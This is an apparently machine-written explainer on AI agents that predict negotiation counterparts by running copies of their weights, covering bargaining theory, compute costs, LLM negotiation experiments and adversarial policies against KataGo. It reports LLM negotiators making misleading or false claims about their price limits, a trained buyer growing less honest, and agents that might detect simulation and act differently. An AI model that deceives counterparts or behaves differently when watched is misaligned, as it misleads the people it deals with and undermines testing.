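# Predicting a counterpart by running copies of its weights, and the advantage of having more compute

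## What running a copy of a counterpart can reveal

An AI agent built on a neural network can exist in many identical copies. The network's output depends on its architecture, the input and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the network on any inputs they choose, as often as their compute allows. If two such agents are negotiating a price and one holds the other's weights, it can test offers on a copy before making a real one. Simulation here means that one agent, the simulator, runs a copy of another, the simulated party, on a chosen input to see what it would do.

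Predicting a counterpart by running copies of its weights is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and in a young literature on bargaining between AI agents. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any effort to settle who gets a contested resource, whether the parties are trading algorithms, opponents in a lawsuit or states with rival AI projects. Researchers who study simulation try to work out which agent can predict the other and which of them benefits from the prediction.

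### Why private information makes bargaining fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two parties can split $100 if they agree on the shares. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party. This is each party's reservation value, the least it would accept in a deal. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so rational parties should find one.

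Two sides may fail to reach a deal because of private information, which is something relevant to the deal that only one side knows. In Fearon's model, one state makes a demand and the other either gives way or fights. A state that knows how much its rival will concede before fighting demands exactly that much, and no war follows. A state that does not know its rival's costs of fighting faces a trade-off, since a larger demand gains more if the rival gives way but is also more likely to lead to war. Unless the demanding state's own costs of war are large, its best demand carries some risk of war.

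Asking a rival how willing it is to fight would reveal nothing if the size of the demand depended on the answer, because the rival would give whatever answer produced the smallest demand, however willing it really was. Fearon's example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already discounted such warnings in a cable three days earlier: "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Acts that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe than words, but they can raise the risk of war.

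Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller both have private information, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place. Running a copy of the counterpart offers a way around this problem, because the party running it no longer depends on what the counterpart chooses to disclose.

DiGiovanni leaves private information out of his model of AI bargaining. He expects it to exist, but doubts that it changes which measures against conflict between AIs are most promising. He may be right about conflict, but private information is the main thing to study for the narrower question of who gets the better price.

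### The procedure

A buyer that holds a copy of the seller would proceed like this:

1. It loads the copy and gives it the input the real seller will have. The weights alone are not enough if, for instance, the seller's lowest price stands in its written instructions.
2. It puts a candidate offer to the copy and records whether the copy accepts.
3. It resets the copy, so that no trace of the earlier offer remains, and repeats the trial. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same offer may succeed in one run and fail in the next.
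4. It does the same for other offers. The result is an acceptance curve: the probability of acceptance for each possible offer.
5. It multiplies each probability by what the buyer would gain at that price, and makes the real seller the offer with the highest product.

Take a buyer to whom the good is worth 100, with these invented results:

| Offer | Share of runs in which the copy accepts | Buyer's gain if accepted | Expected gain |
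|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 50 | 35 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |

The buyer should offer 60, although the copy often accepts less. The expected gain from offering 60 is only slightly higher than from offering 50, so the buyer would need many runs to be sure that 60 is better. With 100 runs per offer, the standard error of the difference in expected gain is about 2.6, which is more than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 2,700 runs per offer. If the seller instead accepts anything at or above a fixed whole-number limit between 0 and 100, seven runs are enough to find the limit, because each answer halves the range in which it can lie.

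A simulator can infer a seller's reservation value, the lowest price it would accept, from how the copy responds to offers. Asking the copy for that price would not help, because a copy of a seller that bluffs would bluff in the same way. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) separates models in which a player gives up utility to learn what others do from models in which it gives up utility to learn what they know. In bargaining, learning what the seller does is a way to learn what it knows.

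*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) formalises this loop. A sender, such as a firm that knows the quality of its product, wants a receiver to buy but does not know how sceptical the receiver is. Before sending its real message, the sender can try a limited number of messages on a simulation of the receiver, which answers "buy" or "don't buy", and can use the answers so far to choose the next trial. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for choosing the trials, and covers senders that pay for each trial and simulations that make mistakes. It treats the receiver's scepticism as fixed, but a counterpart that expects to be tested may be able to change what its copy will accept.

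An agent without the counterpart's weights can run the loop on an imitation of the counterpart. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the record of earlier negotiations and play the opponent. Their agent generated five candidate moves, played each one out against the imitation, and made the one with the best simulated outcome. It did better than the same model without this search in both roles of two negotiation games, whether the model was Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 or Llama 3.3.

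The paper also limits how far off a forecast can be when the imitation is imperfect. The error at each of the opponent's turns is the largest gap between the probabilities that the imitation and the opponent assign to any set of replies. If the final reward is scaled from 0 to 1, the forecast for any strategy is off by at most the sum of these errors. For example, five turns with an error of 0.02 each put the forecast off by at most 0.1. With an exact copy and the exact input, the sum is zero, and only the chance variation between runs remains.

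### What the knowledge is worth

A standard example shows what the buyer could gain. The good is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the seller knows it. The buyer makes one offer, which the seller accepts or rejects.

An offer of *p* succeeds with probability *p*/100 and leaves the buyer 100 − *p*, so the buyer's expected gain is *p*(100 − *p*)/100, which is highest at *p* = 50. At that price, half the deals fail and the buyer's expected gain is 25. A seller who accepts has a reservation value between 0 and 50, so gains 25 on average. Half of sellers accept, so the seller's expected gain is 12.5.

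If the buyer learns the seller's reservation value by running a copy of the seller, it offers exactly that value, or a cent more, and the deal always goes through. The buyer gains 50 on average, and the seller gains at most a cent.

| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not know the reservation value | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Buyer knows it | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Half of the buyer's extra 25 comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. The other half is the seller's loss, so the seller has reason to refuse access even though access increases their combined gains. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from the same observation, that an employer or other principal who learns an agent's type will set terms that leave the agent no better off than with no deal, so the agent does not favour full disclosure.

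Sellers with a reservation value above 50 have less reason to refuse access to their weights, because they would have turned down the uninformed offer anyway and lose nothing by opening them. Suppose all such sellers grant access and the others refuse. The buyer can then infer that a seller who refuses has a value below 50. Its best offer to those sellers is still 50, which they all accept. Every deal goes through, the sellers keep their 12.5 and the buyer gets 37.5. The arrangement is fragile because sellers above 50 gain nothing by taking part unless the buyer pays them slightly more than their reservation value.

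These calculations assume that the buyer makes full use of what it knows, but language models often do not. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries. One side knew both reservation values, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. The less informed side took most of the available gain, 58 to 70 percent as the buyer and 62 to 68 percent as the seller. It opened with bold demands, while the informed side opened more softly and conceded more. A simulator therefore does better to compute its offer from the acceptance curve than to give the curve to a language model and let it bargain.

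### Some terms from game theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the most, given what the other player does. In this game the best response is always to defect, which gives 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Predicting the other player's move therefore does not help by itself. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only one in this game is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 1, although both would prefer the 3 they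 would get if both cooperated.

Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which the players choose a definite move, because the loser would always want to switch. It does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players pick moves at random with fixed probabilities, here one third each. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) describes a contest between programs for this game in which the equilibrium players finished in the middle of the field, because they broke even against everyone while programs that predicted their opponents' habits could win. If a copy of a random player reproduces its random draws, the simulator can win every round. Otherwise the simulator learns only that each move has a one-third chance, which doesn't help it choose its own move.

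Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that a simulated party can end up as the Stackelberg leader, the player whose choice is fixed first, because the simulator sees that choice and responds to it. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, want to meet at one of two cafés. Meeting at the first is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, meeting at the second is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. Meeting at either café is a Nash equilibrium. If Ann takes the lead by texting that she is already sitting in the first café and then switching off her phone, Ben's best response is to join her.

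### Running a program, reading it, proving things about it

Simulation is one of several ways to use access to another agent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares these ways in program games, where each player submits a program that can read or run the other players' programs.

The simplest method is to compare code. A program called CliqueBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, since the other CliqueBot would then defect. But if two programmers write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs defect against each other.

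FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so the opponent's code need not match its own, and two FairBots cooperate with each other. But such a proof may be difficult or impossible to find for a large neural network. Simulation suits agents made of weights because running a network doesn't require understanding how it works.

A run shows the behaviour only for the input the simulator tried, and the copy must match the agent being predicted. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that a capable agent might notice it is in a simulation and behave differently there.

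### Cost, regress and unequal compute

Every run takes money or compute. The buyer in the example should never pay more than 25 to learn the seller's reservation value, because knowing it raises the buyer's expected gain by only 25. If a simulator runs a copy only when the expected benefit is worth the money or compute, the counterpart may get away with behaviour that a run would have exposed.

When both agents hold copies of each other, simulation can lead to a regress. The buyer runs the seller, whose decision involves running the buyer, whose decision involves running the seller, and this continues forever unless something in the programs stops it. Iocaine Powder, an entrant in the rock-paper-scissors contest, faced a mild form of this problem. It had to account for opponents that searched for its pattern and for opponents that predicted it would search for theirs.

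Finally, one agent may have enough compute to run the other, but not vice versa. This difference matters more when the agents themselves simulate. If the counterpart used 1,000 units of compute to reach a decision, a simulator that takes no shortcuts must use as many to reproduce it and still have some left to make its own decision. Two agents with equal compute cannot both do this if each uses all it has. If one agent has more compute, it can, but whether this makes it better off depends on the game.

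## Two language models of different size negotiate

Suppose a shop sells through an agent built on a small language model whose weights anyone can download, and a customer's agent runs on a model a hundred times as large. The customer can test offers on a copy of the shop's model, but how much the customer learns depends on how much of the shop's agent the copy includes.

### The price is in the prompt

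A language model agent starts from a prompt that sets out its role and the facts it needs. In the bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the prompt describes the item and a persona, and gives the agent's reservation price. A rice seller that can go down to $1.25 and one that must get $2.05 run on the same weights, so a buyer that has the weights but not the prompt cannot tell which seller it is facing.

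The weights still help a little, because the buyer can write the missing line itself, run the copy under each possible reservation price and record its opening offers. Suppose the reservation price is equally likely to be either of two values, and the copy opens above $2.80 in 80 percent of runs with the higher value and 40 percent with the lower. If the real seller opens above $2.80, the probability that it has the higher reservation price rises from one half to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds.

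This fails if the seller opens the same way whatever its reservation price, and the offers in the experiments suggest that it does. Agents that had only a range for the other side's reservation price typically opened about a fifth of the way into that range, counting from the end that favored them. If a rice seller had a range of $2.10 to $3.00 for the buyer's limit, it would therefore open at about $2.82, whether its own limit was $1.25 or $2.05. Its later concessions may reveal more about its limit.

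Before each message, the agents wrote one to three sentences about their strategy. The other side never saw these notes. One bread seller planned to open near the top of the buyer's likely range and then concede slowly. A buyer with a copy of the seller that includes its prompt could read such plans as the copy wrote them, as well as learn the price.

### Lying and the use of private information

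In each round of these experiments, both agents simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 negotiations over ten groceries in each of four conditions: both sides knew both reservation prices, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did. They repeated this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

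GPT-5.2 then rated the honesty of the better-informed agents from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). A score of 2 meant the agent kept quiet without misleading anyone. The averages were between 1.01 and 1.26, so the typical agent made claims that were misleading but technically true. How often the agents lied outright is less clear. For the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, 4 to 7 percent of the judge's ratings were 0, compared with 10 to 25 percent of the ratings from a second judge, GLM 5.2. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a bread seller that could accept as little as $1.32 told the buyer it could not go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

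Misleading the other side did not make up for soft bargaining. The less-informed agents, which took most of the gains, made opening offers their opponent could not accept in about two thirds of cases. When both sides knew both prices, agents did this in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the messages in a further test with GPT-5.2, leaving only the prices, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed.

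Models can learn to make better use of what they know. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew both reservation prices, and rewarded it for its share of the gains. Training moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45 percent of the available surplus. When the trained buyer did not know the seller's price, the shift was only 12 to 21 percent, which suggests that it had learned to use the information rather than only to bargain harder. A simulator could train its own agent this way, although the trained buyer also became less honest.

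The experiments with untrained models used the same model on both sides, so they didn't test unequal size. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had different models negotiate with each other and found that negotiating ability rose with model size, and that the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), by Bergemann and colleagues, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each in both roles. The stronger models did about equally well at every price level, while the weaker ones improved only on expensive items, where the wide gap between the two sides' limits leaves more room for mistakes. In procurement talks, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than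 no deal.

These advantages came from bargaining skill, not from running copies. If a large model with access to a small one's weights got the better price, that would not show that the access had helped. To test this, an experimenter would have to use the same two models throughout and vary only whether the large one could run the small one.

### What else a copy needs

The agents of Miceli-Barone and colleagues carried nothing over from one negotiation to the next, but an agent in commercial use may keep notes on earlier deals. A seller with a note that a customer gave in last time may answer differently from a copy without that note. Agents also use tools. In the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Bergemann and colleagues, agents made and answered offers by calling a program that ran the negotiation, so a copy would need that program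 too. If a seller checks its stock before it answers, the copy needs the stock list or a good guess at it.

The copy must also pick its words the same way the agent does. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the operator's settings determine how the agent chooses among them. The most important setting is the temperature. At temperature *T*, the odds between two tokens are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*.

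Suppose a seller's answer depends on one token, and at temperature 1 the odds are 4 to 1 for "accept" over "reject", so it accepts 80 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and at 0.1 they are about a million to one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran their five models at temperature 1, but held the untrained seller at 0.1 while they trained a buyer against it. Simulating the seller at the wrong temperature would produce an acceptance curve that was too steep or too flat.

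Even two runs with the same settings can differ, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, since it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. The chips that run language models may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the reply then changes too. This can prevent a simulator from reproducing one particular reply, but it has little effect on an acceptance curve, which averages over many runs.

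Finally, the seller may not be running the model that the buyer has. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, can change how a model bargains without changing how it talks. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-8B with a version they had fine-tuned to seek profit, in the same negotiation over a bag of salt. Both sellers wrote that they wanted a fair price, but the original asked for $5.50 and the fine-tuned version asked for $7.00. The deal with the fine-tuned seller closed at $6.50, although the salt was worth only $6.17 to the buyer.

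The fine-tuned version consisted of the public weights and a small add-on. A buyer that had tested only the public model would have misjudged the opening price by $1.50, and would not have discovered the error by comparing the messages. Comparing the copy's prices with those the seller had asked in earlier deals would have been a better check.

### What the runs cost

For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight (or parameter) it uses. This estimate leaves out the computation for relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation.

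The number of runs the buyer needs depends on how precisely it must estimate each acceptance rate. If the true rate is *p*, the rate observed in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95 percent of the time. The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where the buyer needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 385 runs, to get within five percentage points. For a rate near 0.9, 139 runs are enough.

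Testing 20 offers at 385 runs each takes 7,700 replies, or 15.4 million tokens if each reply is 2,000 tokens long. About one of the 20 estimates will still be off by more than five points. A buyer needs about 914 runs per offer, or 37 million tokens in total, to be 95 percent confident that all 20 estimates are within five points.

An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, so the 15.4 million tokens take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Simulating it takes only four times as much arithmetic as simulating the small model, but the whole model has to be in memory because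 the next token may go through any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K2 fills 2 terabytes, 125 times as much as the small model's 16 gigabytes.

More recent models show how much these ratios vary. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and activates 41 billion of them. Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, each token passes through 16 of the model's 896 experts.

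| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations for 15.4 million tokens | Memory at two bytes per parameter | Arithmetic and memory, relative to the 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 16 GB | 1 and 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2 TB | 4 and 125 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.35 TB | 5 and 84 |
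| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 TB | 13 and 350 |

Storing Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter reduces it from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4, which is still about as much as ten Nvidia H200 chips can hold at 141 gigabytes each. The compressed copy may answer slightly differently from an original running at higher precision. If each chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of its peak, ten chips would generate the 7,700 replies with Kimi K3 in about 53 minutes. One chip would generate the same number with the 8-billion-parameter model in 41 minutes.

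Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* page lists a price of $2.10 per million output tokens for the company's newest large open-weight model. At that rate, writing 15.4 million tokens would cost about $32. Reading a 1,000-token prompt 7,700 times would add $5, or about 50 cents if the provider stores and reuses its work on the prompt.

In the earlier example with a uniform reservation value, learning that value raised the buyer's expected gain by a quarter of what the good was worth to it. If the runs cost $38, they can pay for themselves only when the good is worth more than about $150. They aren't worth running to buy a bag of rice, unless the buyer expects many deals with the same agent and can reuse the curve.

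### Several rounds and long reasoning

Bargaining usually takes more than one offer. With 20 possible offers in each of three rounds, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences of offers. Running each sequence 385 times, with three replies per run, takes 18.5 billion tokens, which is 1,200 times as many as a single round takes. At the price of Mistral Large 4, the written tokens alone would cost about $39,000.

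If the buyer never lowers its offer, only 1,540 sequences of offers remain to be simulated. It needs far less computation if it also fixes a rule for its later offers, such as splitting the remaining difference, and simulates only from the point that the real talks have reached. Before the first round, it tries each of the 20 offers 385 times and plays every run to the end. It does the same before the second round, when two replies remain, and before the third, when one remains. This takes 46,200 replies, which cost about $194 in written tokens. The buyer then knows the best next offer under its rule, but not necessarily the best plan overall. The agent of Liu and colleagues also limited its search, comparing only five candidate moves.

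A small model that reasons at length can take more compute to simulate than a much larger one that gives short replies. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a faithful copy has to write it too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per reply but allowed Qwen3.5-9B up to 81,920 for its reasoning. If every reply used that full allowance, 7,700 replies would total 631 million tokens. Simulating this 9-billion-parameter model would then take about three and a half times as much arithmetic as simulating Kimi K3 with replies of 2,000 tokens.

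### Whether only the larger side can read the other

The side with the smaller model can still simulate the larger one. A shop whose own agent runs on 8 billion parameters can rent the chips to run Kimi K3 by the hour, or pay a company that already hosts the model. If the contract is worth $10,000, a few dozen or even a few hundred dollars for simulation is a small expense.

Size does matter to an agent that cannot rent chips, such as one that has to run on an offline phone. It also matters when the answer must come within seconds, because the shop would then need many more chips at once.

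Whether the counterpart's weights are public makes a bigger difference than which model is larger. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot had made even its flagship available for anyone to run. Anthropic and OpenAI neither release nor sell the weights of their main Claude and GPT models. A customer whose agent runs on Claude can therefore copy a shop's open model, while the shop cannot copy the customer's. The customer would have this advantage even if its model were the smaller of the two.

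The shop can still pay the provider of a closed model to run it on prompts that the shop writes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues estimate that their experiments cost about $1,000 for four commercial models and the judge. Each model would have been called some 4,000 times if every negotiation had lasted six rounds. That is about 6 cents per call, or 8 cents after allowing for the negotiations that ended early. At those rates, 7,700 replies would cost between $440 and $610.

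Paid access gives the shop less than the weights would. The provider can refuse or limit the shop's queries, can see what the shop is testing, and may update the model between the test and the real negotiation. The shop cannot inspect the network's internal computation or control its random draws. It also lacks the customer's prompt, which the weights alone wouldn't provide either.

### Imitating a larger model

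An agent with neither the counterpart's weights nor paid access to it can train a model of its own on the counterpart's past behaviour. Researchers have studied how well one model can learn to predict another mostly to investigate introspection, which here means whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not learn by watching it.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the model could draw on information its behaviour alone does not supply. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that the model may simply compute the answer it would give internally and then report on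 that. If so, its advantage is much like the one a buyer gets by running a copy of the seller rather than an imitator trained on the seller's past deals.

Later results are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reply to Binder and colleagues that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. If so, a simulator with limited compute would have a promising stand-in in a small model from the counterpart's own family, such as Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model for Mistral Large 3.

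*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for imitation. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model would have answered if its input had been different. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other. Training on the other model's behaviour worked as well as training on its own. But the two models are about the same size, so the result does not show that a small model can predict a far larger one.

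*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found instead that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that greater strength cannot fully make up for a lack of access to the other model, so the larger side's advantage may be smaller than supposed.

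A buyer, however, does not need to predict everything the counterpart might write. It needs to know whether the counterpart will accept a price, and a very small model may be enough for that. Suppose the acceptance rate follows a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 in an S shape:

P(accept offer *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*s*))

Here *m* is the price at which the seller accepts half the time, and *s* determines how gradually the curve rises. With *s* = 5, acceptance climbs from 27 to 73 percent over a ten-dollar range. If the buyer knows *s* and has seen *n* answers to offers near *m*, the standard error of its estimate of *m* is 2*s*/√*n*. With one hundred answers, the buyer can therefore estimate *m* to within about two dollars, at 95 percent confidence. The earlier calculation required 7,700 replies mostly because it was done without assuming anything about the shape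 of the curve.

The savings depend on the assumed shape of the curve being right. A seller with a fixed rule against prices below a round number, or one that rejects suspiciously generous offers, does not follow a smooth curve. Past deals are also weak evidence about offers that nobody has made. If the shop's owner changes the reservation price in the prompt, the buyer needs new observations, whereas with a copy it could change the number and rerun the tests.

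### Dividing limited compute

When an agent has a fixed amount of compute, each run displaces something else it could have computed. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) builds a bargaining model around this choice. In its example, two delivery companies each have their own vehicles and parcels. Planning the routes is too hard to do exactly, so a plan gets better the longer a company works on it. The companies could save mileage by pooling their vehicles and parcels, but they would then need a joint plan as well.

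Each company has the same number of computing steps before a deadline. It can use each step to work on its own routes, the other company's routes or the joint routes, and it cannot see what the other is doing. At the deadline, one company, the proposer, offers the other a payment for pooling. If the other accepts, they carry out the proposer's joint plan, and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If not, each company uses its own plan.

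In this model, a company that knows it can only accept or reject a final offer should spend all its steps on its own routes. Its reservation value is the value of its own plan, and nothing it could learn about the proposer would change that, so predicting the proposer doesn't help it.

If the proposer knows in advance how good each plan will be after any number of steps, it has no reason to work on the other company's routes either. It spends all its steps on the joint plan or all of them on its own, because dividing them would make both plans worse. Suppose the joint plan would be worth 100 at the deadline, its own plan 40 and the other company's plan 45. If the proposer pools and offers the other company 45, it keeps 100 − 45 = 55, which is more than 40, so it works on the joint plan. If the joint plan would be worth only 80, the proposer would keep 35 and would do better to plan its own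 routes.

The proposer may benefit from working on the other company's problem when progress is uncertain. Suppose the other's plan will turn out to be worth 30 or 50, with equal probability, while the joint plan will be worth 100 and the proposer's own plan 20. An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 50. An offer of 30 succeeds half the time and leaves it with 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 on average. If it first worked out the value of the other's plan, it could offer exactly that and keep 60 on average. It should spend steps working out this value as long as doing so lowers the value of the joint plan by less than 10.

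Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that works backwards from the deadline to find the proposer's best use of its steps. The proposer may switch between the three problems several times as results come in. The worst-case running time they give grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps, and their model does not count this work as part of the agents' computation. If neither company knows who will make the offer, in some cases the only equilibrium is for them to choose at random how to divide their compute.

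The model gives both companies equal compute, but the same reasoning applies when the amounts differ. More steps would give the receiver a better plan of its own, so the proposer would have to offer more. The proposer, the only side with a use for prediction, could spend extra steps learning the receiver's limit without neglecting the joint plan.

Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002) extended this to companies that take turns making offers while they compute. When progress is uncertain and more computing can still improve the plans, neither company makes a serious offer before the first deadline, because an early offer would reveal how good its plans are. The company whose turn it is at the deadline becomes the proposer, and the result is the same as with a single offer.

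The 2002 model also covers planning methods that use random numbers. A company that works through its rival's problem does not know which numbers the rival drew, so it can explore the rival's possible plans but cannot tell which one the rival chose. A buyer that runs a copy of a language model without knowing the original's random draws has the same limitation.

In these bargaining models, compute is free until it runs out. Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, let bidders compute as much as they like but charge them for every step. In an ordinary auction with rising bids, bidders with free but limited compute never work out what the item is worth to a rival, because they can watch the bidding, but bidders who pay for each step sometimes do. A bidder that learns that a rival values the item highly can drop out early and avoid the cost of fully working out its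 own valuation. An agent that rents its compute by the token also pays for each step, so it may benefit from studying a rival even when the rival's offers would eventually have revealed the same information for free.

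## A Go program that searched with its opponent's network

In the negotiation experiments, neither agent could run the other. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave one side that ability. They trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. While choosing its moves, the adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output, but it could not read the weights.

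Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Searching with KataGo's network

KataGo's network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. Before it plays, KataGo normally uses the network in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. From a position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

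V(*c*) + α · P(*c*) · √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*))

V(*c*) is the average estimate over the positions explored so far after move *c*, and P(*c*) is the network's probability for that move. S(*x*) and S(*c*) count the positions explored from *x* and from *c* onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours moves the search has hardly tried. Each pass of the search, called a visit, repeats this choice until it reaches a new position, then evaluates that position and updates the averages. After its last visit, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

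An ordinary search picks the opponent's moves with the same rule and network it uses for its own, applied from the opponent's side. The simulated opponent therefore evaluates positions as the searching program does. Wang and colleagues changed this step so that, at KataGo's turns, the adversary's search runs KataGo's network and samples a move from that network's probabilities.

Suppose a trap wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and loses if KataGo defends. An ordinary search that finds the defence will abandon the trap. The adversary's search looks for a best response to KataGo, including its mistakes, so if KataGo's network gives the defence a probability of only 5 percent, the search will put the trap's chance of winning at 95 percent.

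### One query or a whole search

The version of this method that uses less compute runs KataGo's network once at each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, which models KataGo exactly when it plays without search. Search reveals some threats that the network initially misses, so this version tends to underestimate KataGo when it does search. The version that uses more compute runs a full KataGo search at each of those turns. Even this may not predict the exact move, because KataGo's search is partly random.

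The adversary normally used 600 visits per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimates that about 300 of these run KataGo's network and the rest run the adversary's own. One evaluation takes about 33.4 billion operations for KataGo's network and 0.7 billion for the adversary's. A move by the version that uses less compute therefore takes about 10.2 trillion operations, 98 percent of them to run KataGo's network.

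If KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the more compute-intensive version has to evaluate KataGo's network 300 × 4,096, or about 1.2 million, times for each move. That is 300 times as many evaluations as KataGo uses for a move, and the ratio stays the same however much KataGo searches. A simulator that examines many possible futures must run the opponent's search in each of them.

### The two adversaries

The adversary's network started from random weights and learned by playing against a frozen KataGo, using the version of the search that needed less compute. The researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

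A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every game.

They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the ban in place. This adversary sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring with moves a beginner might find, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

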